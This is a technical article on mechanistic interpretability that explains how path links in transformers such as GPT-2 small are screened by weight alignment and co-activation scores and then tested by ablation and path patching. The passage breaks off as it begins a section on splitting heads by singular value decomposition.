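# Pruning input-to-output paths in neural networks by weight and activation similarity

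## Paths, circuits and the need to narrow the search

Similarity-based path pruning is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Information travels from a network's input to its output along very many routes, and most of them probably matter little for any one behaviour. The methods score each step of a route with a quick calculation and discard the steps that score low. The score comes from the network's weights (the numbers that training fixes), its activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input), or both. Researchers can then limit more compute-intensive tests, in which they change something inside the network and watch the output, to the steps that remain.

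A path is a chain of components through which information can travel from an input to an output. Each step in the path, from a component that writes information to a later one that reads it, is called a link or edge. A circuit is a subset of components and links that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. A screen is any score that takes little compute and is used to discard candidates before the causal tests begin. The links that remain after screening are still only candidates, and finding out whether the network depends on them requires an intervention.

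Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards but large enough to show the counting problem.

### The residual stream

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small). Every layer then has an attention block followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, the stream at a given token position is exactly

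x = token embedding + position embedding + the sum of everything earlier components wrote there.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, builds on this identity. It means that a component in layer 9 receives the output of a component in layer 2 directly, whatever the layers between them do. One can therefore multiply the matrix with which the early component writes by the matrix with which the late one reads. The product is an effective weight between the two, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component writes the opposite vector and cancels it. (Real models also rescale the stream before each read, a step called layer normalisation, which this algebra mostly folds into the neighbouring weights.)

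An attention head moves information between token positions. Its query-key matrix, W_QᵀW_K, scores pairs of positions and so determines which earlier tokens the head takes information from. Its output-value matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head takes from those tokens and what vector it writes at the destination. A head has three inputs, the query, the key and the value, so anyone who draws a link into a head has to specify which one it enters.

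An MLP neuron is simpler. It takes the dot product of its input x with a single read direction r, applies a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds g(r·x) times a single write direction w to the stream.

Heads and neurons are not always convenient units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each ideally standing for one thing. A transcoder is a similar dictionary trained to imitate an MLP layer by predicting its output from its input. Both have an encoder that reads through one linear map and a decoder that writes through another, so, as Wang points out, a learned feature can serve as a reader or a writer just as a neuron can. Both are approximations, however, and Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Query Circuits* that such substitutes often fail to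 reconstruct the model's activations faithfully. A link between two learned features is therefore primarily a link in the dictionary.

### Counting the paths

Suppose a network has just two blocks and both are linear, with matrices A₁ and A₂. Each block adds its output to its input, so the whole network computes

(I + A₂)(I + A₁)x = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x.

With two residual blocks, the product of layers expands into a sum of four paths: one that skips both blocks, two that each pass through one block, and one that passes through both. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) described image networks this way in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* and noted that each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Elhage and colleagues applied the same expansion to small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. Their one-layer model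 becomes a direct path from token to prediction plus one path for each head.

At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 attention heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths through the 12 layers, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about three million years. Even this undercounts the paths, because it treats entering a head through its query, key or value as the same route. Separating these gives 74 options per layer and about 2.7 × 10²² paths, still without distinguishing the token positions at which each step happens.

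The sum is exact only for linear networks. Attention comes close, since its output is a linear function of the tokens when the attention patterns are held fixed, but an MLP's output for a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of its outputs for each input. For example, if a block outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and receives 1 from one writer and −2 from another, it outputs 0. Given the two contributions separately, it would output 1 and 0, which add up to 1. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a nonlinear network as a sum of path terms plus a remainder, and shows that in general the remainder does not vanish however many terms of the series one keeps. So 26¹² is the number of routes that information can take, but one cannot measure each route's contribution alone and add them up to get the output.

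A network has far fewer links than paths. Wu and Barez count 32,491 links in GPT-2 small, a figure that can be checked by hand. Each head has three inputs, while each MLP and the final readout have one, and every input can receive from the embedding and each earlier component. Over 12 layers, that gives 31,320 links into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the readout. Testing a link directly takes two runs of the model, so testing them all takes about 65,000 runs per prompt, which is tedious but possible. Researchers do this for very small models. For example, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested every link of a two-layer transformer one at a time.

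This plan does not work for larger models or finer components, for two reasons. First, the number of links grows quickly. Even a small model like Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 at the same level of detail. If single neurons count as components, Wang finds 6.3 × 10⁸ writer–reader pairs in GPT-2 small and 1.3 × 10¹¹ in Pythia-6.9B. Second, disturbing two links together can have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, so single-link effects are not enough to identify the set of links responsible for a behaviour.

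Experiments on an image network give some reason to hope that a search for a small set of important paths could succeed. In a network with 54 blocks, Veit and colleagues found that more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the paths that contributed noticeably to the training gradient were mostly shorter than about 20 blocks. When they deleted 10 blocks at random, which leaves fewer than one path in a thousand, the error rate stayed around 0.2. The gradient result is about how image classifiers learn, and it does not identify the paths behind a particular behaviour of a language model.

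### Three kinds of similarity

Write-to-read alignment compares the direction in which one component writes with the direction along which a later one reads. For single directions, the natural measure is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and one neuron writes along w = (1, 2, 2) while a later neuron reads along r = (2, 1, 2). Their dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, and each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The cosine is therefore 8/(3×3), or about 0.89, so the second neuron reads most of what the first writes. Another neuron that reads along s = (2, −2, 1) has a dot product with w of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. It reads nothing directly from the first neuron, so a screen would drop that link. Composition scores extend this comparison to the matrices of whole attention heads.

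Whether a cosine is notably large depends on the dimension. For random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/d, which Wang uses as a baseline throughout. In three dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.58 in magnitude, so 0.89 is unremarkable. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a typical magnitude is 0.036. But the model has hundreds of millions of neuron pairs, so even if all their directions were random, tens of thousands of pairs would exceed four times that value by chance.

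A high write-to-read score establishes a possible channel. Wang describes the resulting map as showing the channels that the weights permit, not the traffic on any particular text. The cosine stays the same even on inputs where the writing neuron is inactive and contributes nothing. A strong connection also may not be useful. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where researchers at the AI company Anthropic publish, a one-layer model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The correct last token after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions".

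Write-to-write alignment compares the directions in which two components write. It is often used with SAE features, where a high cosine between decoder directions in neighbouring layers suggests that the same direction persists through the network. Since the residual stream carries everything forward, a direction can persist without any component acting on it. The score also doesn't show whether the later component receives input from the earlier one. In the example above, a later neuron might read along s and write along w. Its write-to-write cosine with the first neuron would be 1, but its direct input from that neuron would be zero.

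Co-activation means that two components or features are active on the same inputs, and researchers measure it by correlation or by how often both fire. Unlike the weights, it shows how the network is used on real data. But it does not distinguish a link from a common cause. For example, two neurons that both respond to French text will fire together even if neither receives input from the other. Co-activation may also miss a link that works by suppression, because the downstream component is inactive when the upstream one is active. The measurements also depend on the texts used. Requiring both aligned weights and co-activation removes many coincidences, but the downstream component's output might still have been the same without the upstream component's contribution.

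### Interventions

The standard example of a causal test comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave unfinished sentences about two people to GPT-2 small, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Over many such sentences, the model's raw score, or logit, for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than for the other name.

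Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures how far the gap falls. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used the component's mean output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This mean preserves the information that a name is at a given position, but not which name it is. Another option is to use the component's output from a single other input.

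That last option is also the basis of activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then copies an internal value from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to see what restores it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, treats noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and metric could change the interpretation of the results.

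Even careful ablation can mislead when other parts of the network can compensate for what was removed. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they removed all three, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. A small effect therefore does not prove that a component contributed nothing in the intact model.

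Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. Path patching changes one route and leaves the others alone. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how with two layers f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, the network computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the path through both layers, one replaces the innermost x, in the f₀ within f₁, with a different input and keeps the original in the other three places. If the output hardly changes, that path did not matter for this pair of inputs. The method does not require linearity, so it avoids the remainder that arises in the sum of paths. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies the method to sentences about years. For instance, it patches only the direct path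 from MLP 10 to the output, so that any change must come from that MLP and not from later components.

Faithfulness asks the same question of a whole circuit: with everything outside it ablated, how closely does the circuit reproduce the full model's behaviour? The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the logit gap. A common normalised version, with L for performance, is

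(L of circuit − L of model on corrupted input) / (L of model − L of model on corrupted input),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit no better than the corrupted run. It behaves badly when the denominator is small. On one multiple-choice question Wu and Barez report a model score of −0.04, a corrupted score of −0.16 and a circuit score of 0.10, which comes out at 2.15. They propose measuring the distance from the model's own score in either direction and stopping at zero, and on that scale the same circuit gets 0. A high score has its own weakness. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one suffices, each is perfectly faithful alone, and a researcher who finds one has missed half of what the model does.

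### What a screen keeps and loses

Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller or faster, and for that purpose any cut that preserves accuracy is acceptable. Pruning for explanation leaves the model unchanged and aims to describe what it does, so a smaller network that reaches the same answers by another route counts as a failure. The techniques can be combined, as in *APP* (2025), which uses task-specific pruning to speed up path patching.

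Precision is the share of links kept by a screen that are causal, and recall is the share of all causal links that the screen keeps. Measuring either requires a reference list of causal links. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) took theirs from circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand. On the greater-than task, their program, which tests links by patching, kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 links in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, so precision against that reference was 100%. This result does not give the recall, and the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the reference.

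Because causal links are so rare, even a good screen will usually have low precision. Suppose 68 of the 32,491 links are causal, and a screen keeps 90% of those and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest. It returns about 61 causal links and 324 false ones, a precision of 16%. This still cuts the number of patching tests by a factor of more than 80, and the tests can weed out the false links. But the 7 causal links that the screen discarded stay lost unless someone looks for them, so recall matters more than precision for a screen that precedes causal tests.

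The longer a path is, the more likely the screen is to miss at least one of its links. The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences contains a chain of five links. It runs from the token embedding to a head that looks at the previous token, then to the key of an induction head (one that finds earlier occurrences of the current token), the value of a head that signals the repeated name, the query of a name mover, and finally the output. If each link independently survives the screen with probability 0.9, the whole chain survives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the whole chain to survive with probability 0.9, each link would have to survive with probability of about 0.98.

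Misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. A screen that cannot detect one kind of link will miss it everywhere, while parallel heads can provide a second chain when the first one breaks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much an incomplete set of paths explains in a two-layer model. They kept only the paths named in the textbook account of induction heads, which continue a phrase that has occurred before. On a scale where 0% means ignoring the induction heads and 100% means matching the full model, restricting the paths into the value, query or key alone explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect, respectively. Restricting all three at once explained 28%. Adding some short paths that the account had left out, chiefly those in which a first-layer head passes on a transformed copy of the token at its own position, raised that 28% to 49%.

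## Scoring links between attention heads from weights and from co-activation

Most links in a transformer run between attention heads, at least when the components are whole heads and MLP blocks. Of the 31,320 links into heads in GPT-2 small, 28,512 start at another head, and the rest start at the embedding or an MLP. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for head-to-head links that needs only the weights, and most later methods for screening these links build on that score or are meant to replace it.

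### The composition score

A later head can use an earlier head's output through its query, key or value. Let OV_w be the output-value matrix of the earlier head (the writer), and let QK_r and OV_r be the query-key and output-value matrices of the later head (the reader). The reader scores a pair of token positions as x_iᵀ QK_r x_j, where position i receives information and position j supplies it. If the writer's output is part of x_j, it enters through the reader's key, and its effect depends on the product QK_r OV_w. If the output is part of x_i, it enters through the query, and the product is QK_rᵀ OV_w. Both routes change which tokens the reader attends to. The value route, with the product OV_r OV_w, changes what the reader copies from them. Two heads linked through the value act like a single head that moves information in two hops.

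Induction heads rely on the key route. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "Smith" records that "Mary" came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses this record as a key. At the second "Mary", the induction head's query matches the key at "Smith", and the head copies "Smith" forward as the prediction. This works only if the induction head's key side reads the directions in which the previous-token head writes.

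The composition score measures the size of the relevant product relative to the sizes of its two factors:

score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here W is OV_w, and R is QK_r, QK_rᵀ or OV_r, depending on the route. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found high key-composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads, while value composition contributed little.

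### The coupling coefficient

Elhage and colleagues used the score on a few heads in small models. Wang applies the same ratio to every writer and every later reader, including neurons and the embedding matrices, in seven models and calls it the coupling coefficient, C. For two neurons, R and W are single vectors and C is the absolute cosine between them.

For heads, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a gain (its singular value) that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction. Let p_k be the share of the reader's total squared gain that falls on its k-th input direction, let q_l be the writer's share on its l-th output direction, and let θ_kl be the angle between the two. Then

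C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl,

summed over all pairs of directions. The score is high only if the writer's strong output directions line up with the reader's strong input directions.

Suppose the stream has four dimensions, the reader R is diag(3, 1, 0, 0) and the writer W is diag(1, 0, 1, 0). R's squared gains are 9 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 on axis 1 and 0.1 on axis 2. W's shares are 0.5 each on axes 1 and 3. R and W share only axis 1, so C² = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The definition gives the same answer, because RW has a single nonzero entry, 3, and the norms of R and W are √10 and √2, so C = 3/√20, or about 0.67.

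Wang calculates the chance level of C² by keeping both sets of gains and randomly rotating one side. Each squared cosine then averages 1/d, as it does for any random directions, so their weighted average, C², also averages exactly 1/d, whatever the weights and for every kind of link. In the example, the chance level is 0.25, so a C² of 0.45 is 1.8 times chance.

The gains affect both how widely C² varies around 1/d and the highest value it can reach. C equals 1 only when reader and writer each have a single direction and the two coincide. In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 directions in a stream of 768 dimensions. If two heads used the same 64 directions with equal gains, C² would be 1/64 and C only 0.125. That is the highest score these two heads could reach, though it would be weak for two neurons. Wang derives the exact variance of C² under random rotation and expresses each score as a number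 of standard deviations above or below chance.

### From above chance to a shortlist

In a randomly initialised network, 2–3% of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many score more than two below. Training greatly increases both shares. In GPT-2 small, 55% of links into keys are above that range and 34% are below it. The figures are 61% and 27% for queries, and 25% and 65% for values. Most value links are therefore weaker than a random arrangement would give, which is consistent with what Elhage and colleagues saw in small models. Wang does not know why. In the two Pythia models whose training Wang followed, the strong links into keys and queries appear within the first thousand training steps, and most of the unusually weak links develop later.

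Averaged over the three routes, 47% of links score at least two standard deviations above chance. A screen with that threshold would keep about 13,400 of the 28,512 candidates and eliminate roughly half the patching tests. The benchmark is too easy because it tests whether two heads are randomly oriented to each other, and after training almost no pair is.

Wang therefore compares each link with others of its own kind. A kind is one route (key, query or value) at one separation in layers, which makes 33 groups in GPT-2 small. Within a group, the score becomes

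z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the group's scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would let the strongest links inflate the spread against which they are judged. When Wang tried this, 61% of the selected links disappeared.

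The last step controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected links that are flukes. Each z becomes a p-value, the probability that an ordinary pair scores at least as high. The procedure sorts the m p-values for a route from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the first k links. Each route has 9,504 candidates, so if 350 pass, the cut-off is 0.05 × 350/9,504, or about 0.0018. This is roughly 2.9 standard deviations, and Wang's actual thresholds lie between 2.8 and 3.2. Across all routes, 1,051 of the 28,512 links remain, about 1 in 27.

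The 5% limit applies to false discoveries, which here are links whose scores belong to the ordinary bulk of their group. About 53 of the 1,051 selected links may therefore be unexceptional, but the procedure does not estimate how many of the other 998 are causal. It also compares each link only with others in its group, so if every link in a group mattered, it would treat their common strength as normal and select only the outliers. Wang recognises this problem for the embedding, which nearly every head reads, and selects no links from it. A complete path from input to output therefore needs links outside this shortlist.

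The reduction is smaller in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the same procedure keeps 115,164 of 1,523,712 head-to-head links, or 7.6%. Testing the remaining links by patching would still take about 230,000 runs per prompt.

### Ablating a community of heads

Wang next connected any two heads that had at least one selected link between them and divided the resulting graph with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more internal links than expected from the number of links each head has. It found five communities in GPT-2 small. One of them, with 30 heads, contains all five heads that behave most like induction heads and two of the three name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit. The best-known previous-token head, head 11 of layer 4, is also the top-scoring head-to-key writer for each of the five induction heads. The procedure used no prior information about these heads, so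 it recovers at least one established type of link from weights alone.

To test the community, Wang used prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the same 128. Only the second block can be predicted, by copying from the first, so the difference in average loss between the blocks measures the model's copying ability. In the intact model the losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a difference of 12.40. Wang then replaced the output of all 30 heads in the community with its mean over such prompts. This raised the loss on the second block to 11.76 nats and hardly changed the loss on the first, which reduced the difference by 94.7%. Doing the same to five random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, reduced it by a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

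The five induction heads alone account for 60.8%, so the community includes heads that a search for the typical induction pattern would miss. Ablating the other 25 heads without the five removes 72.9%, but the contributions of those 25 are hard to separate. Ablating the previous-token head alone removes only 1.9%, despite its top-ranked links. Ablating the remaining 24 removes 13.5%, while one of the five random sets matched to them removed 36.1%. Ablating all 25 together does far more damage than these separate effects would suggest, as expected if some heads act as backups for others.

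Wang repeated the test on five more models. The table gives the share of copying ability removed in each case. One set of controls has the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the other has the same total number, drawn from outside the community. Where a layer has too few outside heads, the layer-matched controls include some of the community's heads. The GPT-2 small controls come from a new random draw, so their figures differ slightly from the 1.9% above.

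| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched controls | Outside controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
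| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result is clear in the two smaller GPT-2 models. It is more striking in GPT-2 medium, where removing the five induction heads has almost no effect but removing the community nearly abolishes copying. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads does almost as much damage as removing the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, so even a real effect would barely narrow the search. Half of the heads in its layer-matched controls also belong to the community, and ablating those controls removes 90.5% of copying. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests broad damage as well as a loss of copying.

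### Neuron pairs that align and fire together

GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron writes and a neuron in a later layer reads. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more. The trained model has 140,927. Wang calls pairs at 0.5 or above "wires" and finds 2,066 of them, while effectively none would be expected by chance. The highest cosine is 0.89.

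On natural text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of wired neurons is 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This rules out the worry that the strongest links in a weight-based screen connect neurons whose activations are unrelated. A common cause could still explain the correlation. Because the figure uses absolute values, it also mixes pairs that fire together with pairs in which one neuron is active when the other is not. A stronger test would remove the first neuron's contribution from the second neuron's input and measure the change.

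Wang ran a related intervention on links from neurons into heads, ranking neurons by the sum of their squared coupling coefficients with the five induction heads and fixing the top 1,000 at their average activations. This removed 19.5% of copying in GPT-2 small, while matched random sets removed a median of 0.1%. In Pythia-160m the figures were 37.1% and 5.1%, with a much larger loss of performance on ordinary text. Fixing only the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% in either model. The ranking therefore helps identify large groups of neurons that affect copying, but a high rank is a poor guide to any one neuron's importance. The intervention also removes everything those neurons send to other components, so it does not isolate their links to the induction heads.

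### Subspace overlap without gains

A few directions with large gains can dominate the composition score. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, regard this as a defect and propose a score that drops the gains entirely. Each head's output matrix spans a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and so do its query, key and value matrices. The projection kernel measures the overlap of two such subspaces through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The score is the sum of the squared cosines,

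PK = Σ cos² θ_i,

which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

In the four-dimensional example, the reader uses axes 1 and 2 and the writer uses axes 1 and 3. The planes share one axis, so PK is 1, which equals the chance level of 2²/4. The coupling coefficient for the same pair was 1.8 times chance. Swapping the reader's gain shares, to 0.1 on axis 1 and 0.9 on axis 2, would lower C² to 0.05, a fifth of chance, but leave PK at 1.

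Which answer is better depends on whether the gains reflect how much the network uses each direction. A reading head can have a key direction that no query ever matches. Such a direction cannot affect the attention pattern, so Wang uses the full query-key matrix to exclude it, whereas the projection kernel uses the key matrix alone and counts it in full. However, Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the composition score changes substantially under standard rewritings meant only to simplify the weights. Wang avoids some of this ambiguity by always folding layer normalisation into the reading matrices first.

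The weight and co-activation scores rank all head pairs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is an artefact of leaving out pairs that score low on both. Still, a screen keeps only the top-ranked pairs, so the links it keeps depend largely on which score is used.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two scores on GPT-2 small, where they labelled 36 of the 144 heads as having known roles in the Mary-and-John task. They ranked all head pairs by each score and checked how early the labelled heads appeared. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, the share of labelled heads, so the composition score is barely informative on this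 test. The projection kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

This evaluation credits a pair for containing labelled heads, whether or not the link between them is real, so it measures how well a score finds important heads. The strongest individual links give a more direct check of whether a score finds real links. The top 20 query links include some from a head that signals the repeated name to several name movers, and the top 20 key links include some from previous-token heads to induction heads. Both types agree with earlier causal work. Only one of the top 20 value links joins two labelled heads, both of them late heads related to the name movers. The known path for these sentences needs a value link from an induction head to a head that signals the repeated name, so a screen that kept only the top 20 value links would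 cut the path in the middle.

Head 7 of layer 4, by contrast, has strong links but no clear role. It overlaps highly with many earlier writers and many later readers. This pattern led Yamagiwa and colleagues to find that the head mostly attends to its own position. Such a head can pass information along, but the residual stream already carries the same information past it. The researchers leave open how much the head itself contributes.

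### Grouping heads by when they focus

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) starts from activations instead of weights. It uses two ordinary transformers (Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B) and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only a few of the 64 expert MLPs in a layer. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu records the largest attention weight that each head gives to any token from a chosen position. A high value means that the head is focused on some token, but doesn't show which one. A head counts as "on" when this value exceeds the head's own median, so every head is on for half the texts, and heads differ only in which texts those are.

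Xu then predicts each head's state from the states of all the others by logistic regression. The fitted coefficients estimate how strongly two heads' states are associated after accounting for the other heads. A clustering algorithm groups the heads using these coefficients, and Xu picks one group to ablate in each test. Xu relies partly on existing labels for what the heads attend to when choosing the number of clusters and the group to ablate.

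Xu sets the outputs of the group's heads to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing each of five random sets of the same number of heads. Xu requires the loss to rise and the accuracy and the correct token's logit to fall, with at least one effect well outside the range for the random sets. The table gives the changes in loss and in the correct token's logit. The synthetic texts contain a repeated pattern for the model to continue.

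| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Random sets, mean ± s.d. | Change in correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural (one routing group) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |

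Xu counts the first four as passes but considers the Pythia synthetic case a weak one. The OLMo result on natural text has the best support, with accuracy falling from 27.8% to 10.4%. But all ten heads in that group are in the first two layers, while the general protocol draws its random sets from anywhere in the model. Early heads may matter more, and only controls from the same layers, like Wang's, could rule that out. OLMo gets only 1% of answers right on the synthetic texts before any ablation, so there is little pattern-copying for ablation to disrupt.

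For Pythia on natural text, the main evidence is the logit of the correct token, which Xu recommends as the primary measure. A raw logit is weak evidence because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. The loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the correct token's logit. If the average loss rose by 0.05 while the correct logit fell by 3.00, the logarithm must have fallen by 2.95, so a drop in the competing logits matched most of the drop in the correct one. Xu attributes the gap to later layers that reconstruct the missing output, but a shift common to all tokens would produce the same gap. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

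In OLMoE, a solid statistical pattern failed when tested by removing heads. Clustering all the natural texts together produced almost no match with the labels. Xu then split the texts into four sets by which experts the model used on them, and in one set of 637 texts the clusters matched the labels about as well as in the ordinary models. None of ten random four-way splits did as well, so the match is unlikely to come from smaller samples alone. Yet removing the 22 selected heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on those texts and by 1.25 on the others. The correct logit also fell on the 637 texts, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, so the two measures give opposite results there. Zeroing is also a harsh intervention, and Xu notes that replacing outputs with their means might give a different result.

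Xu also followed known types of head through training and found that a head's attention pattern may not match its causal importance. After 512 training steps, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a sharp previous-token pattern, but removing them did no harm. After 1,000 steps in OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. The signal used for clustering has the same weakness because it comes from attention weights, which show when a head is focused but not what it writes.

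Co-activation is also limited as a screen for paths because it can group heads that have no link between them. The five heads in OLMo's synthetic group form a tight cluster, but they are all in layer 0 and run in parallel, so none of them can receive another's output. The clusters also depend on the texts, and Xu found little agreement between those from synthetic and natural text in the same model.

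### What the ablations leave open about links

Wang's 94.7% is evidence about the set of 30 heads as a whole, because ablating them removes every link into and out of them, whether or not the map selected it. Redrawing the map's links among the same 30 heads at random would give exactly the same number. The link scores helped find the set, which supports the scores indirectly, but dozens of the links inside it could have no effect.

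Path patching could settle this for particular behaviours. Testing all 1,051 selected links would take about 2,100 runs per prompt and would measure the screen's precision. Measuring recall would also require testing some of the 27,461 discarded links. If 300 randomly chosen discarded links were all irrelevant, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the discarded links are causal, which would still allow for up to about 275 missed links.

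The map also shows only possible channels, so a link with a high coefficient may carry nothing on a given input. Chaining links into a path adds another uncertainty, because layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the input. This doesn't change the ranking of links into a single reading head, but it means that the product of the coefficients along a path can't be treated as the path's strength.

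Wang tested only the copying of repeated tokens. Wang chose which community to ablate because its function was already known, and did not examine the other four. The ablated community includes two name movers, but Wang did not measure how the ablation affects sentences like the one about Mary and John. Induction is also an easy case for a map of heads because it depends mostly on attention heads. Recall of facts would be a harder test because it depends more on MLPs.

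Two heads may sometimes score highly without any connection specific to the pair, because many heads use the same few directions. Wang pooled the couplings of all heads to find the directions they read and write most, then picked the two that carried the most positional information relative to token content. Deleting these two directions from the residual stream removed 82–96% of copying in six models, but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats.

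A whole-head score can also miss a narrow connection. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small have equal gains on all 64 of their directions, share exactly one direction, and are otherwise perpendicular. Then C² is (1/64)², or about 0.00024, less than a fifth of the chance level of 0.0013. The projection kernel is 1, against 5.3 by chance. Screening by either score would discard the link, even if the shared direction carried the only signal that a behaviour depends on. This is the main reason to split heads into their singular components and score those separately.

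## Low-rank channels between heads and the paths one prompt uses

A low-rank channel is a connection between heads that uses only a few of a head's directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) showed in *Talking Heads* that the whole-head composition score easily misses such channels in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that causal experiments had already linked did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers therefore split each head into simpler pieces and scored the pieces separately.

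### Splitting a head into components

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of components:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

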